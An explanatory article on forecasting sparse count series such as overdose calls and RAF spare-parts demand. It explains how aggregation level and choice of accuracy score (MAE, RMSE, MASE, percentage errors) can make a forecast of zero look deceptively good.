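# Forecasting sparse count time series: misleading accuracy scores and the choice of aggregation level

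## Sparse count series and how zeros multiply at fine grain

A count series is the number of times something happened in each of a sequence of equal periods, such as burglaries per week, deaths per day, or orders for a spare part per month. Hospitals, shops, air forces and police departments forecast such series to decide what to stock and where to send people. Many of these series are sparse, meaning that most of their values are zero. Sparse series are hard to forecast because a long run of zeros holds little information. Their forecasts are also hard to evaluate because several common accuracy scores favour forecasting zero for every period.

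In an imaginary rural county, ambulance crews attend an average of 2.6 suspected opioid overdoses a year. A weekly log of those calls is mostly zeros, with a 1 about every twenty weeks. The grain of the log is the size of the unit it counts in, here one week, one county and one kind of call. The county could also log by day or year, by postcode or region, by drug or for all emergencies together. Aggregation is adding the counts up to a coarser unit. The zero share is the fraction of periods with a count of zero, or of period-and-place cells when the log covers many places.

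A series is intermittent if runs of zeros separate its positive values. It is lumpy if those positive values also vary widely in size. For example, a depot might sell none of a certain bolt for months, then 2, then 60, then 5. There is no agreed share of zeros that makes a series intermittent. Practitioners use cut-offs of 10%, 15% or 20% zeros, and Svetunkov and Sroginis (2025), in *Why do zeroes happen?*, found no theory behind any of them.

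### What splitting does to a series

Suppose that overdoses in the county happen independently of one another, and that the chance of one in any stretch of time is proportional to the length of the stretch. These are the assumptions behind the Poisson distribution, the standard starting point for counts. If λ is the expected count in a period, the chance of seeing exactly k events is λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!. For k = 0 everything but the exponential drops out:

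chance of a zero = e^(−λ)

With 2.6 events expected in a year, the chance of an empty year is e^(−2.6), or about 7%. The expected count for a week is 2.6/52 = 0.05, so the chance of an empty week is e^(−0.05), or about 95%. The people, drugs and ambulances are the same in both cases, and only the length of the period differs. The two figures are consistent, since an empty year is 52 empty weeks in a row and 0.9512^52 is about 0.074.

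Splitting the county into smaller areas also produces more zeros. Ten equal districts would each average 0.26 overdoses a year, so 77% of their yearly counts and 99.5% of their weekly counts would be zero.

The weekly log consists almost entirely of zeros and ones, with two or more overdoses in a week only about once in 16 years. If the rate is constant, weekly records are no better than yearly ones for estimating it. Ten years of records contain about 26 overdoses either way, and the estimate is uncertain by about half an overdose a year. Weekly records can also show timing, such as a bad season or a cluster after a new supply arrives, but 26 overdoses in 520 weeks are too few to show much of it.

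### Where zeros come from

A low rate alone is enough to fill a series with zeros. Real data often have more zeros than a Poisson distribution with the same mean would produce, for two different reasons.

Places may differ in their rates. Pool a few busy counties with many quiet ones, and the quiet ones supply more zeros than a county with the average rate would. If the rates follow a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves over positive numbers), the pooled counts follow the negative binomial distribution. Gudavadze (2026), in *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure*, uses this construction for airline routes with few bookings. The negative binomial has a mean μ and a size r, its variance is μ + μ²/r instead of the Poisson's μ, and

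chance of a zero = (r / (r + μ))^r

A small r means that the rates differ a lot, and as r grows the formula approaches e^(−μ).

The event may also be impossible in some places. Feng (2021), in *A comparison of zero-inflated and hurdle models for modeling zero-inflated count data*, separates structural zeros, which come from people who are not at risk at all, from sampling zeros, which come from people at risk to whom nothing happened. A zero-inflated distribution mixes the two. With probability π the count is zero for structural reasons, and otherwise it comes from an ordinary count distribution whose own chance of a zero is f(0):

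chance of a zero = π + (1 − π) · f(0)

In *A Comparison of Zero-Inflated Models for Modern Biomedical Data* (2024), a negative binomial distribution with mean 2.5 and size 5 gives a zero 13.2% of the time. Adding 25% structural zeros raises that to 34.9%.

A hurdle distribution sets the probability of a zero directly with one parameter, again written π. Positive counts follow a count distribution f with its zero removed and the remaining probabilities multiplied by (1 − π) / (1 − f(0)). Since π can take any value from 0 to 1, a hurdle model can also fit data with fewer zeros than f would give, which a zero-inflated mixture cannot.

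A data set is also called zero-inflated if it has more zeros than expected under the fitted count distribution, so the label depends on which distribution the analyst fitted. The same counts can be zero-inflated relative to a Poisson distribution but not relative to a negative binomial.

The table below applies the formulas to a large group of counties that average 2.6 overdoses a year per county. In the first column of results, every county has that rate. In the second, rates follow a gamma distribution with r = 0.5, so most counties are well below the average and a few are far above it. In the third, a quarter of the counties never have overdoses and each of the others has a rate of 3.47.

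| Period | Same rate everywhere | Rates differ | A quarter cannot have the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 7% | 40% | 27% |
| Quarter | 52% | 66% | 57% |
| Month | 81% | 84% | 81% |
| Week | 95.1% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Day | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The three groups look very different in yearly data, but their weekly zero shares are within a quarter of a percentage point of each other, so the weekly zero share alone is almost no help in telling them apart. Adding up the weeks for each county recovers the difference.

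Mullen, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation and Assessment of Machine Learning Models for Forecasting Suspected Opioid Overdoses*, counted ambulance calls for suspected overdoses in Kentucky's 120 counties and found that 55% of county-weeks had none. If all the counties shared one Poisson rate, each would average about 2.6 calls a month, and 7% of county-months would have no calls. The observed share was 23%. Even by year, 2.5% of county-years had no calls, where a shared rate would leave almost none. Differences between counties are the obvious explanation, though changes in a county's own rate over the years would also widen the gap between the observed and expected shares.

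Identifying the mechanism from counts alone is harder than the formulas suggest. In *Accounting for Excess Zeros and Sample Selection* (1994), Greene warned that excess zeros "can masquerade as overdispersion", meaning a variance larger than the mean. Haslett, Parnell and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Excess Zeros in Count Data*, give theoretical reasons why the data often can't show which model is best. They also cite a 2005 comparison by the ecologist David Warton, who fitted the competing models to 1,672 species-abundance variables from 20 data sets and saw little need to model extra zeros explicitly.

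In their worked example, 64 of 270 apple shoots in a rooting experiment grew no roots, and 62 of those had 16 hours of light a day instead of 8. A model with one constant probability of an extra zero spreads the zeros over both lighting conditions, and then gets the average number of roots wrong as well.

The same argument arose in research on road crashes, where some analysts explained the many crash-free junctions and road segments by supposing that certain sites are perfectly safe. Lord, Washington and Ivan (2005), in *Poisson, Poisson-gamma and zero-inflated regression models of motor vehicle crashes*, simulated crashes without any perfectly safe sites and still got the "excess" zeros. The zeros came from low exposure (few vehicles passing) and from badly chosen scales of time and space. They advised choosing the scale more carefully, or letting crash rates differ between sites, before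 assuming that some sites are perfectly safe.

Gudavadze's test for zero inflation is similar. The analyst fits a good count model, removes the periods when the event could not have occurred, and only then checks whether there are clearly more zeros left than the model predicts. A route with no flights on a given day has zero exposure, so the analyst should not record it as a day when nobody wanted to fly.

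Some zeros, as in that last case, are false. A shop that has run out of a product records no sales even if customers ask for it, and a field ecologist can miss an animal that is present. A method trained on such sales records learns to treat stockouts as low demand. Svetunkov and Sroginis tried to detect false zeros automatically by flagging improbably long gaps between sales. In simulations where a product sold in 90% of periods, the method separated false gaps from true ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Where the product sold in only 10% of periods, it scored 0.47, no better than guessing. False zeros are therefore hardest to find in the sparsest series, where a forecaster needs stock records or opening hours to identify them.

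### Four types of demand

Research on spare parts and retail has its own way of sorting series, and its vocabulary turns up throughout the literature on sparse counts. It uses two numbers. The average interval between demands is the mean number of periods from one positive value to the next, and it is close to 1 / (1 − zero share). The squared variation of demand sizes is the variance of the positive values divided by the square of their mean. Cuts at 1.32 and 0.49 produce four boxes:

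| | Squared variation up to 0.49 | Squared variation above 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| **Average interval up to 1.32** | smooth | erratic |
| **Average interval above 1.32** | intermittent | lumpy |

An average interval of 1.32 periods between nonzero counts corresponds to a zero share of about 24%. A Poisson series exceeds that share when its expected count falls below about 1.4 per period. Poisson counts never fall in the right-hand column, because the squared coefficient of variation of their positive values peaks near 0.30. A lumpy series needs another source of variation, such as customers who order by the box.

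Published data sets fall into all four boxes. The first four rows below give the median series in collections that Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026) assembled in *fable.intermittent* to test forecasting methods. The last row comes from *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026), a study of 4,558 industrial materials.

| Series | Zero share | Average interval | Squared variation | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
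| Car parts, monthly | 22% | 1.26 | 0.35 | smooth |
| Pasta products, daily | 24% | 1.25 | 0.61 | erratic |
| Walmart products, daily | 51% | 2.06 | 0.37 | intermittent |
| Royal Air Force parts, monthly | 90% | 10.50 | 0.46 | intermittent |
| Industrial materials, monthly | 70% | 4.04 | 2.46 | lumpy |

The demand categories are less reliable than they look. *Accuracy Is Not Service* reports a squared coefficient of variation of 0.63 for the same 5,000 Royal Air Force parts, which would classify them as lumpy.

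In *On the categorization of demand patterns* (2005), Syntetos, Boylan and Croston based the cutoffs on a choice between two forecasting methods. Earlier schemes had set their cutoffs by managerial judgement or to suit one data set. Croston's method smooths the sizes of demands and the intervals between them separately, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed interval. The Syntetos-Boylan method scales Croston's forecast down slightly because it tends to be too high. The researchers compared the theoretical mean squared errors of the two methods, assuming that demand is equally likely to occur in every period. When the interval is above 1.32 or the variation is above 0.49, the Syntetos-Boylan method has the lower error for any realistic amount of smoothing.

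In the remaining corner, neither method is always better. With a squared variation of 0.15, for example, Croston's method is better only up to an interval of 1.20. The three assigned the whole corner to Croston's method because the differences there were small. Kostenko and Hyndman later replaced the straight cutoffs with a curve.

They then checked the rule on 3,000 car-part series, of which 1,271 were smooth, 974 intermittent, 441 erratic and 314 lumpy. The rule picked the better method more often than chance would explain. But these series ran for only 24 months, and none had an average interval above two months, compared with about ten months for the Royal Air Force parts.

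So 1.32 is the point where one formula starts to outperform another, and it doesn't indicate whether a series is too sparse to forecast. Many users now sort their series into the four boxes and then apply a machine-learning method for which the boxes are irrelevant. Svetunkov and Sroginis complain that the original purpose "seems to have been lost over the years."

A series' category also depends on the grain. In *Another look at estimators for intermittent demand*, Petropoulos, Kourentzes and Nikolopoulos (2016) use a toy series of 21 periods, with demands of 3, 1, 8, 2, 5, 1, 4 and 3 in periods 1, 3, 6, 10, 12, 16, 17 and 21, and zeros elsewhere. The series is intermittent, with zeros in 62% of periods and an average interval of 2.6 periods between demands. Summed over every three periods, it becomes 4, 8, 0, 7, 0, 5, 3, with an average interval of 1.4, which is still barely intermittent.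 Summed over every seven, it becomes 12, 7, 8, which is smooth.

### Grain and score

Anyone who forecasts such data has to choose a grain and a score, ideally before choosing a method. The grain determines how many zeros the series contains, and it should suit the forecast's purpose. A naloxone budget needs a yearly figure, while an ambulance roster needs a much finer one. The score is the rule for grading forecasts against outcomes, and so for ranking methods. The two choices interact. In the imaginary county, a forecast of zero is exactly right in 95% of weeks but only 7% of years.

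## Why a forecast of zero scores well

Suppose two people forecast the number of overdoses in the imaginary county every week. One always forecasts zero. The other knows the true rate and always forecasts 0.05. Only the second forecast is useful for planning, because it adds up to the right total over a year, while the first adds up to zero.

Two common scores for single-number forecasts like these, called point forecasts, are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE). The MAE is the average size of the errors, regardless of direction. The RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. Lower is better for both. On the weekly data, forecasting zero gives about half the MAE of forecasting the true rate, and an RMSE only 2.5% higher.

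### Which forecast minimises which score

Take squared error first. Let m be the mean of the outcomes and f a forecast that stays the same in every period. The error for an outcome y splits into two parts:

f − y = (f − m) + (m − y)

Squaring this gives (f − m)² + 2(f − m)(m − y) + (m − y)². Now average over all the outcomes. The middle term vanishes, because the outcomes lie as far above their mean as below it, and the last term becomes the variance. So

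average squared error = variance + (f − m)²

The forecast does not affect the variance. The other term, the squared bias, is zero only when f equals m, so forecasting the mean gives the lowest squared error and therefore the lowest RMSE.

For absolute error, start with a forecast of zero and raise it a little. The error grows by that amount in every period with a zero and shrinks by the same amount in every period with a positive count. Raising the forecast helps only while more outcomes lie above it than at or below it, so the best forecast is the median, the value with half the outcomes on either side. If at least half the periods are zero, the median is zero and raising the forecast never helps. For counts with mean m and zero share z, any forecast f between 0 and 1 has

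MAE = m + (2z − 1) · f

When more than half of the periods have a count of zero, the MAE rises as the forecast moves away from zero. For a Poisson series, this happens when the expected count is below about 0.69 per period.

The size of the positive values doesn't change which forecast has the lower MAE. Morlidge's *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* gives an example with five periods, two with demands of 5 and 10 and three with zero. The mean is 3. Forecasting 3 every time gives an MAE of 3.6, and forecasting zero gives 3.0. If the demands were 50 and 100, the two scores would be 36 and 30. In the original example, the mean forecast has the lower mean squared error (MSE, the square of the RMSE), at 16 compared with 25 for zero.

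If exactly half the periods are zero, 2z − 1 is zero and every forecast between 0 and 1 has the same MAE. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues, 2013) includes a simulation of 100,000 periods in which half had demand, almost always of one unit. Two smoothing methods and the zero forecast all had an MAE between 0.499 and 0.500. The paper ranks the three, but those differences are noise.

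Squared error and absolute error are both valid scores, but the first suits forecasts of the mean and the second suits forecasts of the median. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) calls it incoherent to grade a forecaster's reported means on absolute error. A forecaster who knew the score in advance would have reported the median. Following earlier work by Gneiting and Kolassa, the paper recommends announcing either the score or the quantity wanted, such as the mean or median, before anyone makes a forecast. Both scores are widely used. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), squared error is the most popular in academic work, followed by absolute error and absolute percentage error.

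### One county, week by week

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the weekly count has a variance of 0.05. A forecast of the true rate has no bias, so its average squared error equals the variance. The zero forecast adds a squared bias of 0.05², or 0.0025. For the MAE, the formula above gives 0.05 for the zero forecast and 0.05 + 0.902 × 0.05, or about 0.095, for the true rate.

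| Weekly forecast | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | √0.0525 = 0.229 | 0.050 |
| True rate, 0.05 | √0.0500 = 0.224 | 0.095 |

Forecasting the true mean (f = m) gives an MAE of 2 × z × m, which is 2z times the MAE of the zero forecast, or 1.9 times when 95% of the values are zero. Half of the true mean's error comes from the weeks without an overdose, where its forecast of 0.05 is always slightly too high. Similarly, in the industrial data of *Accuracy Is Not Service*, 53–54% of the absolute error of Croston's method and the Syntetos-Boylan method comes from months with no demand. Any method can cut that part of its error by forecasting lower.

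RMSE puts the two forecasts in the right order but barely separates them. Dividing one by the other gives

RMSE of zero / RMSE of true mean = √(1 + mean² / variance)

For a Poisson series, mean²/variance equals the mean, so the ratio here is √1.05, or 1.025. The ratio is closer to 1 when events are larger and rarer. If overdoses in the county came in clusters of ten, one cluster every 200 weeks on average, the mean would still be 0.05 a week, but the variance would be 0.5, and the zero forecast's RMSE would be only 0.25% higher than the true mean's.

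The same ratio can be calculated from the two numbers researchers use to sort demand series. If p is the share of periods with any demand and v is the squared variation of the demand sizes, then mean²/variance = p / (1 + v − p). For a series with the median values of the Royal Air Force parts in the previous section (90% zeros, squared variation 0.46), forecasting zero gives an RMSE 3.6% higher than forecasting the true mean. The RMSE is 4.6% higher for the industrial materials and 54% higher for the car parts, which have only 22% zeros.

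A simulation in the Modern Forecasting blog post *Are you sure you're precise?* has 150 periods, with demand in about 40% of them. Nonzero demand averages 30 units, with a standard deviation of 10. For these values, the formula gives an RMSE 25% higher for the zero forecast than for the mean. Over the last 50 periods, the zero forecast's RMSE was 26% higher than that of a forecast equal to the average of the first 100. The zero forecast had the lower MAE, at 12.4 compared with 15.4.

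Random variation can also easily hide a gap of 2.5%. On squared error, a forecast of zero scores better than a forecast of m whenever the average outcome in the test period is below m/2. In the county, a year of weekly tests has 2.6 expected overdoses, so zero scores better if there are none or one. That happens in 27% of years, even though m is the true rate. Over ten years of weekly tests, the chance falls to about 0.2%. A short test period may also have no overdoses, as in 52% of the county's quarters, and the zero forecast is then perfect by any score.

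### Adding the weeks up

Summed over a year, the zero forecast is 0 and the true-rate forecast is 2.6. The annual count has a variance of 2.6, so the RMSE is √(2.6 + 2.6²) = 3.06 for the zero forecast and √2.6 = 1.61 for the true rate, which makes the zero forecast's RMSE 90% higher. Over 52 independent weeks, the variance grows only by a factor of 52, because errors in different weeks partly cancel. The squared bias grows by a factor of 52², or 2,704, because the zero forecast is too low by the same amount every week. Over k independent periods, the zero forecast's RMSE is √(1 + k · mean²/variance) times that of the true rate, where the mean and variance are those of a single period.

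| Period | RMSE, zero | RMSE, true mean | MAE, zero | MAE, true mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Week | 0.229 | 0.224 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| Month | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Quarter | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Year | 3.06 | 1.61 | 2.60 | 1.31 |

The two forecasts swap order on MAE between the quarter and the year, as the share of zeros falls below one half. On RMSE their order is the same at every grain, and only the size of the gap changes. Aggregation makes the zero forecast's bias, which adds little to the error in any one week, visible in the score. It doesn't add evidence, because a single annual comparison favours zero if the year has fewer than 1.3 overdoses, and the same condition applies to 52 weekly comparisons.

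Only forecasts of the mean can be relied on to add up across levels. The weekly medians in the county are all zero, but the median of the annual count is 2. A forecaster who minimises MAE at both levels will therefore publish weekly forecasts that contradict the annual one. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example of two products whose demand follows the same skewed distribution, with a mean of 2 and a median of about 1.68. The means add up to 4, which is the mean of the total. The medians add up to 3.36, but the median of the total is 3.67 if the two products sell independently, 3.42 if they tend to sell together and 3.83 if one sells when the other doesn't. The commentary concludes that forecasts which have to add up across levels should be scored on squared error. It allows MAE for symmetric distributions, but notes that daily sales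 of single products in single shops are not symmetrically distributed.

### When the mean has to be estimated

So far the rival of the zero forecast has known the true rate. A real forecaster has to estimate it, and the average of n independent past periods has an error variance of its own, variance/n. The expected squared errors for the next period are then

zero forecast: variance + mean²

average of n past periods: variance + variance/n

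A forecast of zero scores better if n × mean² is smaller than the variance. For Poisson data this reduces to n × mean < 1, or fewer than one event expected in the whole history. That means fewer than 20 weeks of records for the county, and fewer than 200 weeks for one of the ten equal districts in the previous section, with 0.26 overdoses a year.

For Poisson data, the recording period again makes no difference, but adding districts together helps because the combined history holds more events. A forecast needs more history to beat zero when demand sizes are irregular. If customers arrive at random and order varying amounts, a forecast of zero scores better when the history holds fewer than 1 + v expected orders, where v is again the squared variation of the sizes. For the industrial materials, v is 2.46, so the threshold is about three and a half orders.

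Many forecasting methods give less weight to older data, so a long history helps them less than it should. Simple exponential smoothing moves its forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards each new value. With a fraction of 0.1, it is about as accurate on a steady series as an average of the last 19 periods. In the county, 19 weeks is just short of the 20 needed, so the zero forecast has a slightly lower expected squared error than this method however many years of data there are. With a fraction of 0.3, the equivalent average covers fewer than six periods. This discounting may partly explain why the zero forecast beat exponential smoothing even on RMSE in the Royal Air Force stock records used in Teunter and Duncan's *Forecasting intermittent demand* (2006).

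Zero is still not the best forecast, because some fraction of the average does better than either zero or the full average. At the break-even point of 20 weeks, zero and the average both have an expected squared error 0.0025 above the minimum, while half the average is only 0.00125 above it. The best fraction is n × mean² / (n × mean² + variance). This depends on the unknown mean, so in practice a forecaster has to estimate the fraction from similar series. Gudavadze's model for airline routes does this in effect, because it assumes that the routes' rates come from one distribution.

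### Percentage errors and MASE

Businesses often prefer percentage errors because a 10% error means roughly the same for a fast seller as for a slow one. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual value and averages the results, so it is undefined when any actual value is zero. In the simulations of *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), the MAPE was undefined for every intermittent series, so the comparison left out the kind of data on which the error measures disagreed most.

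Forecasting software has often avoided the division by zero in MAPE by skipping periods whose actual value is zero. In the county, that leaves only the weeks with an overdose, nearly all of which have exactly one. A forecast of one overdose every week would get a MAPE of about 1%, although it is 20 times too high. Another proposal is to use 1 as the denominator when the actual value is zero. The denominator is then 1 in nearly every week, so the score is almost the same as the MAE, and a forecast of zero again scores best.

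The symmetric MAPE divides by the average of the forecast and the actual value instead. The textbook chapter *Error measures* points out that any positive forecast, whether 0.05 or 500, then has an error of 200% when the actual value is zero. If a correct forecast of zero counts as no error, the zero forecast for the county scores about 10%, and every forecast above zero scores at least 190%.

Percentage errors favour low forecasts even when the data contain no zeros, because an error of a given size is a larger percentage of a small actual value. The chapter illustrates this with Kolassa and Martin's example of forecasting the roll of a die. Always forecasting the mean, 3.5, gives an expected MAPE of 71%. A forecast of 3 gives 61%, and a forecast of 2 gives 52%.

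*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as the standard measure of accuracy. MASE divides a forecast's MAE by the MAE of the naive forecast, which repeats the last value, on the past data. The paper compared measures on three real series, including monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers, and only MASE had no infinite or undefined values on any of them. MASE is infinite or undefined only if every past value is the same.

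MASE avoids the division by zero but still favours the zero forecast on sparse data. For any one series its denominator is the same for all methods, so it ranks them exactly as MAE does. The denominator also makes the zero forecast look skilful. The naive forecast makes two errors for each isolated event, one in the week of the event and one in the week after, so on very sparse data its MAE is close to twice the mean. In the county it is 0.095 a week, which gives the zero forecast a MASE of 0.53 and the true rate a MASE of 1.00. A reader would conclude from these scores that forecasting zero nearly halves the error of the naive forecast and that forecasting the true rate is no better than the naive forecast. On annual counts the ranking reverses, with a MASE of 1.47 for the zero forecast and 0.74 for the true rate.

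Morlidge named the two difficulties the denominator problem and the numerator problem, and wrote that the second had largely gone unnoticed by practitioners and researchers. The numerator problem affects his own earlier argument that, on data without trend or season, no method should get its MAE below about 0.7 times that of the naive forecast. He derived this limit by taking the square root of 0.5, the corresponding limit for squared errors. This conversion holds for errors with a bell-shaped distribution, but on the county's weekly data the zero forecast has a ratio of 0.53. In his test, 9% of 880 products from a company with many intermittent items had ratios below 0.7, compared with 2% of 124 products from a company with little intermittent demand. Low forecasts for sparse products could explain some of that difference, but so could real patterns in the monthly data.

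In *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting* (2016), Kolassa called the MAE, MASE and weighted MAPE (the MAE divided by mean demand) "inherently unsuitable for count data". He proposed forecasting and scoring whole distributions instead of single numbers. Prestwich and colleagues repeat a separate criticism by Kolassa and Schütz, that two series with identical forecasts and outcomes can have different MASEs because their histories differ.

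### Repairs and their own problems

The simplest fix is to scale squared errors instead of absolute ones. *Biasedness of Forecasts Errors for Intermittent Demand Data* (Doszyń, 2020) proposed the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), which Prestwich and colleagues had already listed in 2013. It divides the squared error by that of the naive forecast on past data and takes the square root. The true mean scores best, but by the same narrow margin as with RMSE. In the county, the expected scores would be about 0.71 for the true rate and 0.72 for zero.

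Morlidge objected to squared errors because a few large ones can dominate the score, and intermittent series are especially prone to outliers. He suggested the bias-adjusted error instead. It adds the absolute value of the average signed error (the bias) to the average distance of the individual errors from that average (the spread). In his five-period example, the mean forecast has no bias and a spread of 3.6, so it scores 3.6. The zero forecast has the same spread but is 3 too low on average, so it scores 6.6. All flat forecasts have the same spread, so the mean always scores best among them. Morlidge weights the two parts equally, which he presents as an assumption that a business can change.

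Prestwich and colleagues proposed a bigger change, a family of mean-based measures. These compare each forecast with the mean of the process that generates the demand instead of with the demand itself. The mean is positive as long as there is any demand, so percentage errors can be calculated even for periods with zero demand. The mean is known for simulated data, but the analyst has to estimate it for real data, for example with a moving average of earlier and later observations.

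Their results for one simulated series show what the change does. Demand occurs in 20% of the periods and its size varies widely.

| Method | MAE | MSE | Mean-based MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero forecast | 0.77 | 7.36 | 0.60 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.26 | 7.10 | 0.37 |
| Syntetos-Boylan | 1.23 | 6.83 | 0.07 |

In every row, the MSE exceeds the last column by between 6.73 and 6.76. This difference is the variance of the demand, which no forecast can remove. On data like these, the mean-based score is the ordinary squared error without that noise, so forecasts that differ by a few percent in MSE differ several-fold in the mean-based score.

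The paper judges scores by whether they rank a Croston-type method first, exponential smoothing second and a forecast of zero last. It adopts this order as an axiom because it matches what practitioners have come to prefer, and accepts that some researchers will disagree. On this basis, it also rejects squared error. In a further simulation, demand is 0 or 1 and comes in streaks, with each value equal to the previous one 70% of the time. Exponential smoothing had an MSE of 0.245 and the Croston-type method 0.264, which the paper counts as a wrong ranking.

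The mean-based score seems misleading here. A constant forecast of 0.5, the true long-run mean, has an MSE of 0.25, and exponential smoothing has a lower MSE because the last value helps to predict the next one. The mean-based score ranks the constant forecast higher because it compares every forecast with 0.5, even when the chance of a demand in the next period is 0.7 or 0.3.

Morlidge and Doszyń make the same criticism in general terms. Morlidge objects that mean-based measures treat every deviation from the mean as noise, so a forecast that follows real ups and downs can score worse than a flat one. Doszyń objects that the actual values in the forecast period no longer matter. On real data, the analyst must also choose an estimate of the mean, and a method that resembles that estimate will score well for that reason alone. Mean-based measures are safest in simulations, where the true mean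 is known and can vary over time.

### Scores at different grains

In the table of periods above, the RMSE of the true mean falls from 1.61 for annual counts to 0.084 for daily ones, although the forecast is the same 2.6 overdoses a year throughout. The RMSE falls because shorter periods have smaller counts. A forecaster who moved from annual to daily data could therefore report a 95% reduction in RMSE without improving the forecast.

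Dividing the RMSE by the mean count doesn't help, because it reverses the trend. The RMSE of the same forecast is 0.62 times the mean count for a year, 4.5 times for a week and 11.8 times for a day. MASE also rises, from 0.74 to 1.00, but for the zero forecast it falls from 1.47 to about 0.50. A forecaster can't tell from any of these numbers which aggregation level to use.

*The Granularity Paradox* (Moreira, 2026) found the same effect in real data, though not in sparse counts. The data are a single series of the values of Portuguese public contracts for IT services from 2012 to 2024, which run to millions per month. Moreira forecast a year ahead with ten models at six levels of aggregation, from annual to daily, and measured the RMSE and the cumulative error, which is the difference between the forecast and actual totals for the year as a percentage of the actual total.

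| Model | Grain | RMSE | Cumulative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt-Winters | Monthly | 12.62 million | 19% |
| Holt-Winters | Daily | 5.34 million | 426% |
| Linear regression | Monthly | 11.55 million | 16% |
| Linear regression | Daily | 0.65 million | 16% |

Holt-Winters is a smoothing method that tracks a level, a trend and a season. Its RMSE more than halved from the monthly to the daily version, while its forecast for the year went from poor to wildly wrong. Moreira attributes this to the daily model having to forecast 365 steps ahead instead of 12, using its own earlier forecasts as inputs. Linear regression doesn't reuse its forecasts, and its cumulative error stayed at 16–17% at all six aggregation levels. Its RMSE still fell to one eighteenth of the monthly figure, the same shrinkage as in the table above but in another setting.

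When models are compared at the same aggregation level, RMSE does show that Holt-Winters failed: its daily RMSE is eight times that of linear regression. Finer data helped some models. The cumulative error of one neural network fell from 20% with monthly data to 4% with daily data, although Moreira ran it with only one random seed and cautions against relying on the exact figure.

Smaller areas have the same effect as shorter periods. Pherwani, Hass and Yanchenko (2024), in *Spatiotemporal Modeling and Forecasting at Scale with Dynamic Generalized Linear Models*, simulated the movements of 10,909 people over 28 days and counted how many were in each map cell every 15 minutes. They then forecast the next count using three cell sizes.

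| Average cell area | Cells | RMSE | MAE | Zero-adjusted percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 km² | 103 | 65.6 | 36.2 | 64 |
| 0.32 km² | 3,938 | 9.2 | 3.8 | 23 |
| 4,948 m² | 42,038 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 8 |

The researchers attribute the improvement in the first two scores to the lower counts in smaller cells, and they warn that it is hard to predict when someone will appear in a cell that is empty more than 70% of the time. The percentage score in the last column also falls as cells get emptier, whatever the model's skill, so it is not independent support for small cells. A forecast of zero scores 0% when the cell is empty and 100% when it isn't, so its average score equals the share of periods with anyone present. The researchers also scored the median of each forecast distribution. At the finest aggregation level, most cells were empty more than half the time, so many of those medians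 were probably zero.

A score can be compared with the best score anyone could expect at that aggregation level. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* that the Poisson distribution often sets a practical limit in retail, and that an MAE alone doesn't show whether an error is unavoidable Poisson noise or something worse. For the county, the Poisson limit on the RMSE is 0.224 for a week and 1.61 for a year. The limit puts scores at different levels in context, but even the zero forecast comes within 2.5% of it at the weekly level.

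To compare a weekly method with an annual one, the analyst has to add up the weekly forecasts and score both methods on the same annual counts. This works only if the weekly forecasts are forecasts of the mean. If the weekly method were fitted by minimising absolute error, its annual total for the county would be zero.

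## Royal Air Force spare parts: methods for intermittent demand

The Royal Air Force (RAF) series cover 5,000 consumable parts, such as valves, diodes, screws and cables. They were the sparsest in the earlier table of demand categories, with zeros in about 90% of months. According to *Intermittent demand forecasting* (Babai, Syntetos and Teunter, 2014), the monthly records cover the 84 months from January 1996 to December 2002. The median part had a demand every nine months on average, for just under four units at a time, so its seven-year record holds about nine demands. Some parts had far larger single demands, of up to 1,330 units.

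The lead time, from placing an order to receiving it, averaged nine months and could reach 24. The RAF therefore had to set stock levels for roughly the next nine months from about nine past demands per part. The parts cost from 0.3p to £4,962.

### A forecast that peaks at the wrong moment

At the time of Teunter and Duncan's study, the RAF forecast demand for these parts with simple exponential smoothing. Each month, the forecast closes a fixed fraction α, the smoothing constant, of the gap between it and that month's demand, so it falls a little in every month without demand and jumps when a demand occurs. As Tipi notes in *Forecasting Sales of Slow-moving Items*, it is highest just after a demand and lowest just before one.

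The timing of the peak is a problem because the RAF uses an order-up-to policy. After each demand, it orders enough to bring the stock, including units already on order, back up to a set level. The RAF therefore places its orders when the forecast is at its peak.

The size of the error follows from the smoothing formula. Suppose demands average s units and come every g months on average, so that the true rate is s/g a month. Just after a demand, the forecast is α times the demand plus 1 − α times the previous forecast, which averages s/g. Dividing by the true rate gives

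forecast just after a demand / true rate = 1 + α · (g − 1)

When demand occurs every ten months and the smoothing constant is 0.15, the forecast behind a typical order is 2.35 times what it should be. A constant of 0.05 reduces that to 1.45. *Forecasting in airforce supply chains*, a case study by Boeing and the University of Southampton, found a constant of 0.01 in use for RAF helicopter parts. That nearly removes the excess, but it makes the forecast about as slow to react as an average of the last 199 months. According to the study, 0.01 is probably too low.

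### Croston's method and its two successors

Croston's 1972 method forecasts demand by dividing a smoothed demand size by a smoothed interval between demands. It updates both estimates only when a demand occurs, so the forecast stays the same through any run of zeros.

An imaginary part shows how this works. Its records suggest a demand for 4 units every 10 months, or 0.4 units a month, and a demand has just occurred. The next demands are for 9 units in month 5 and 2 units in month 19, with none after that. The smoothing constant is 0.2, which is fairly high but keeps the arithmetic simple.

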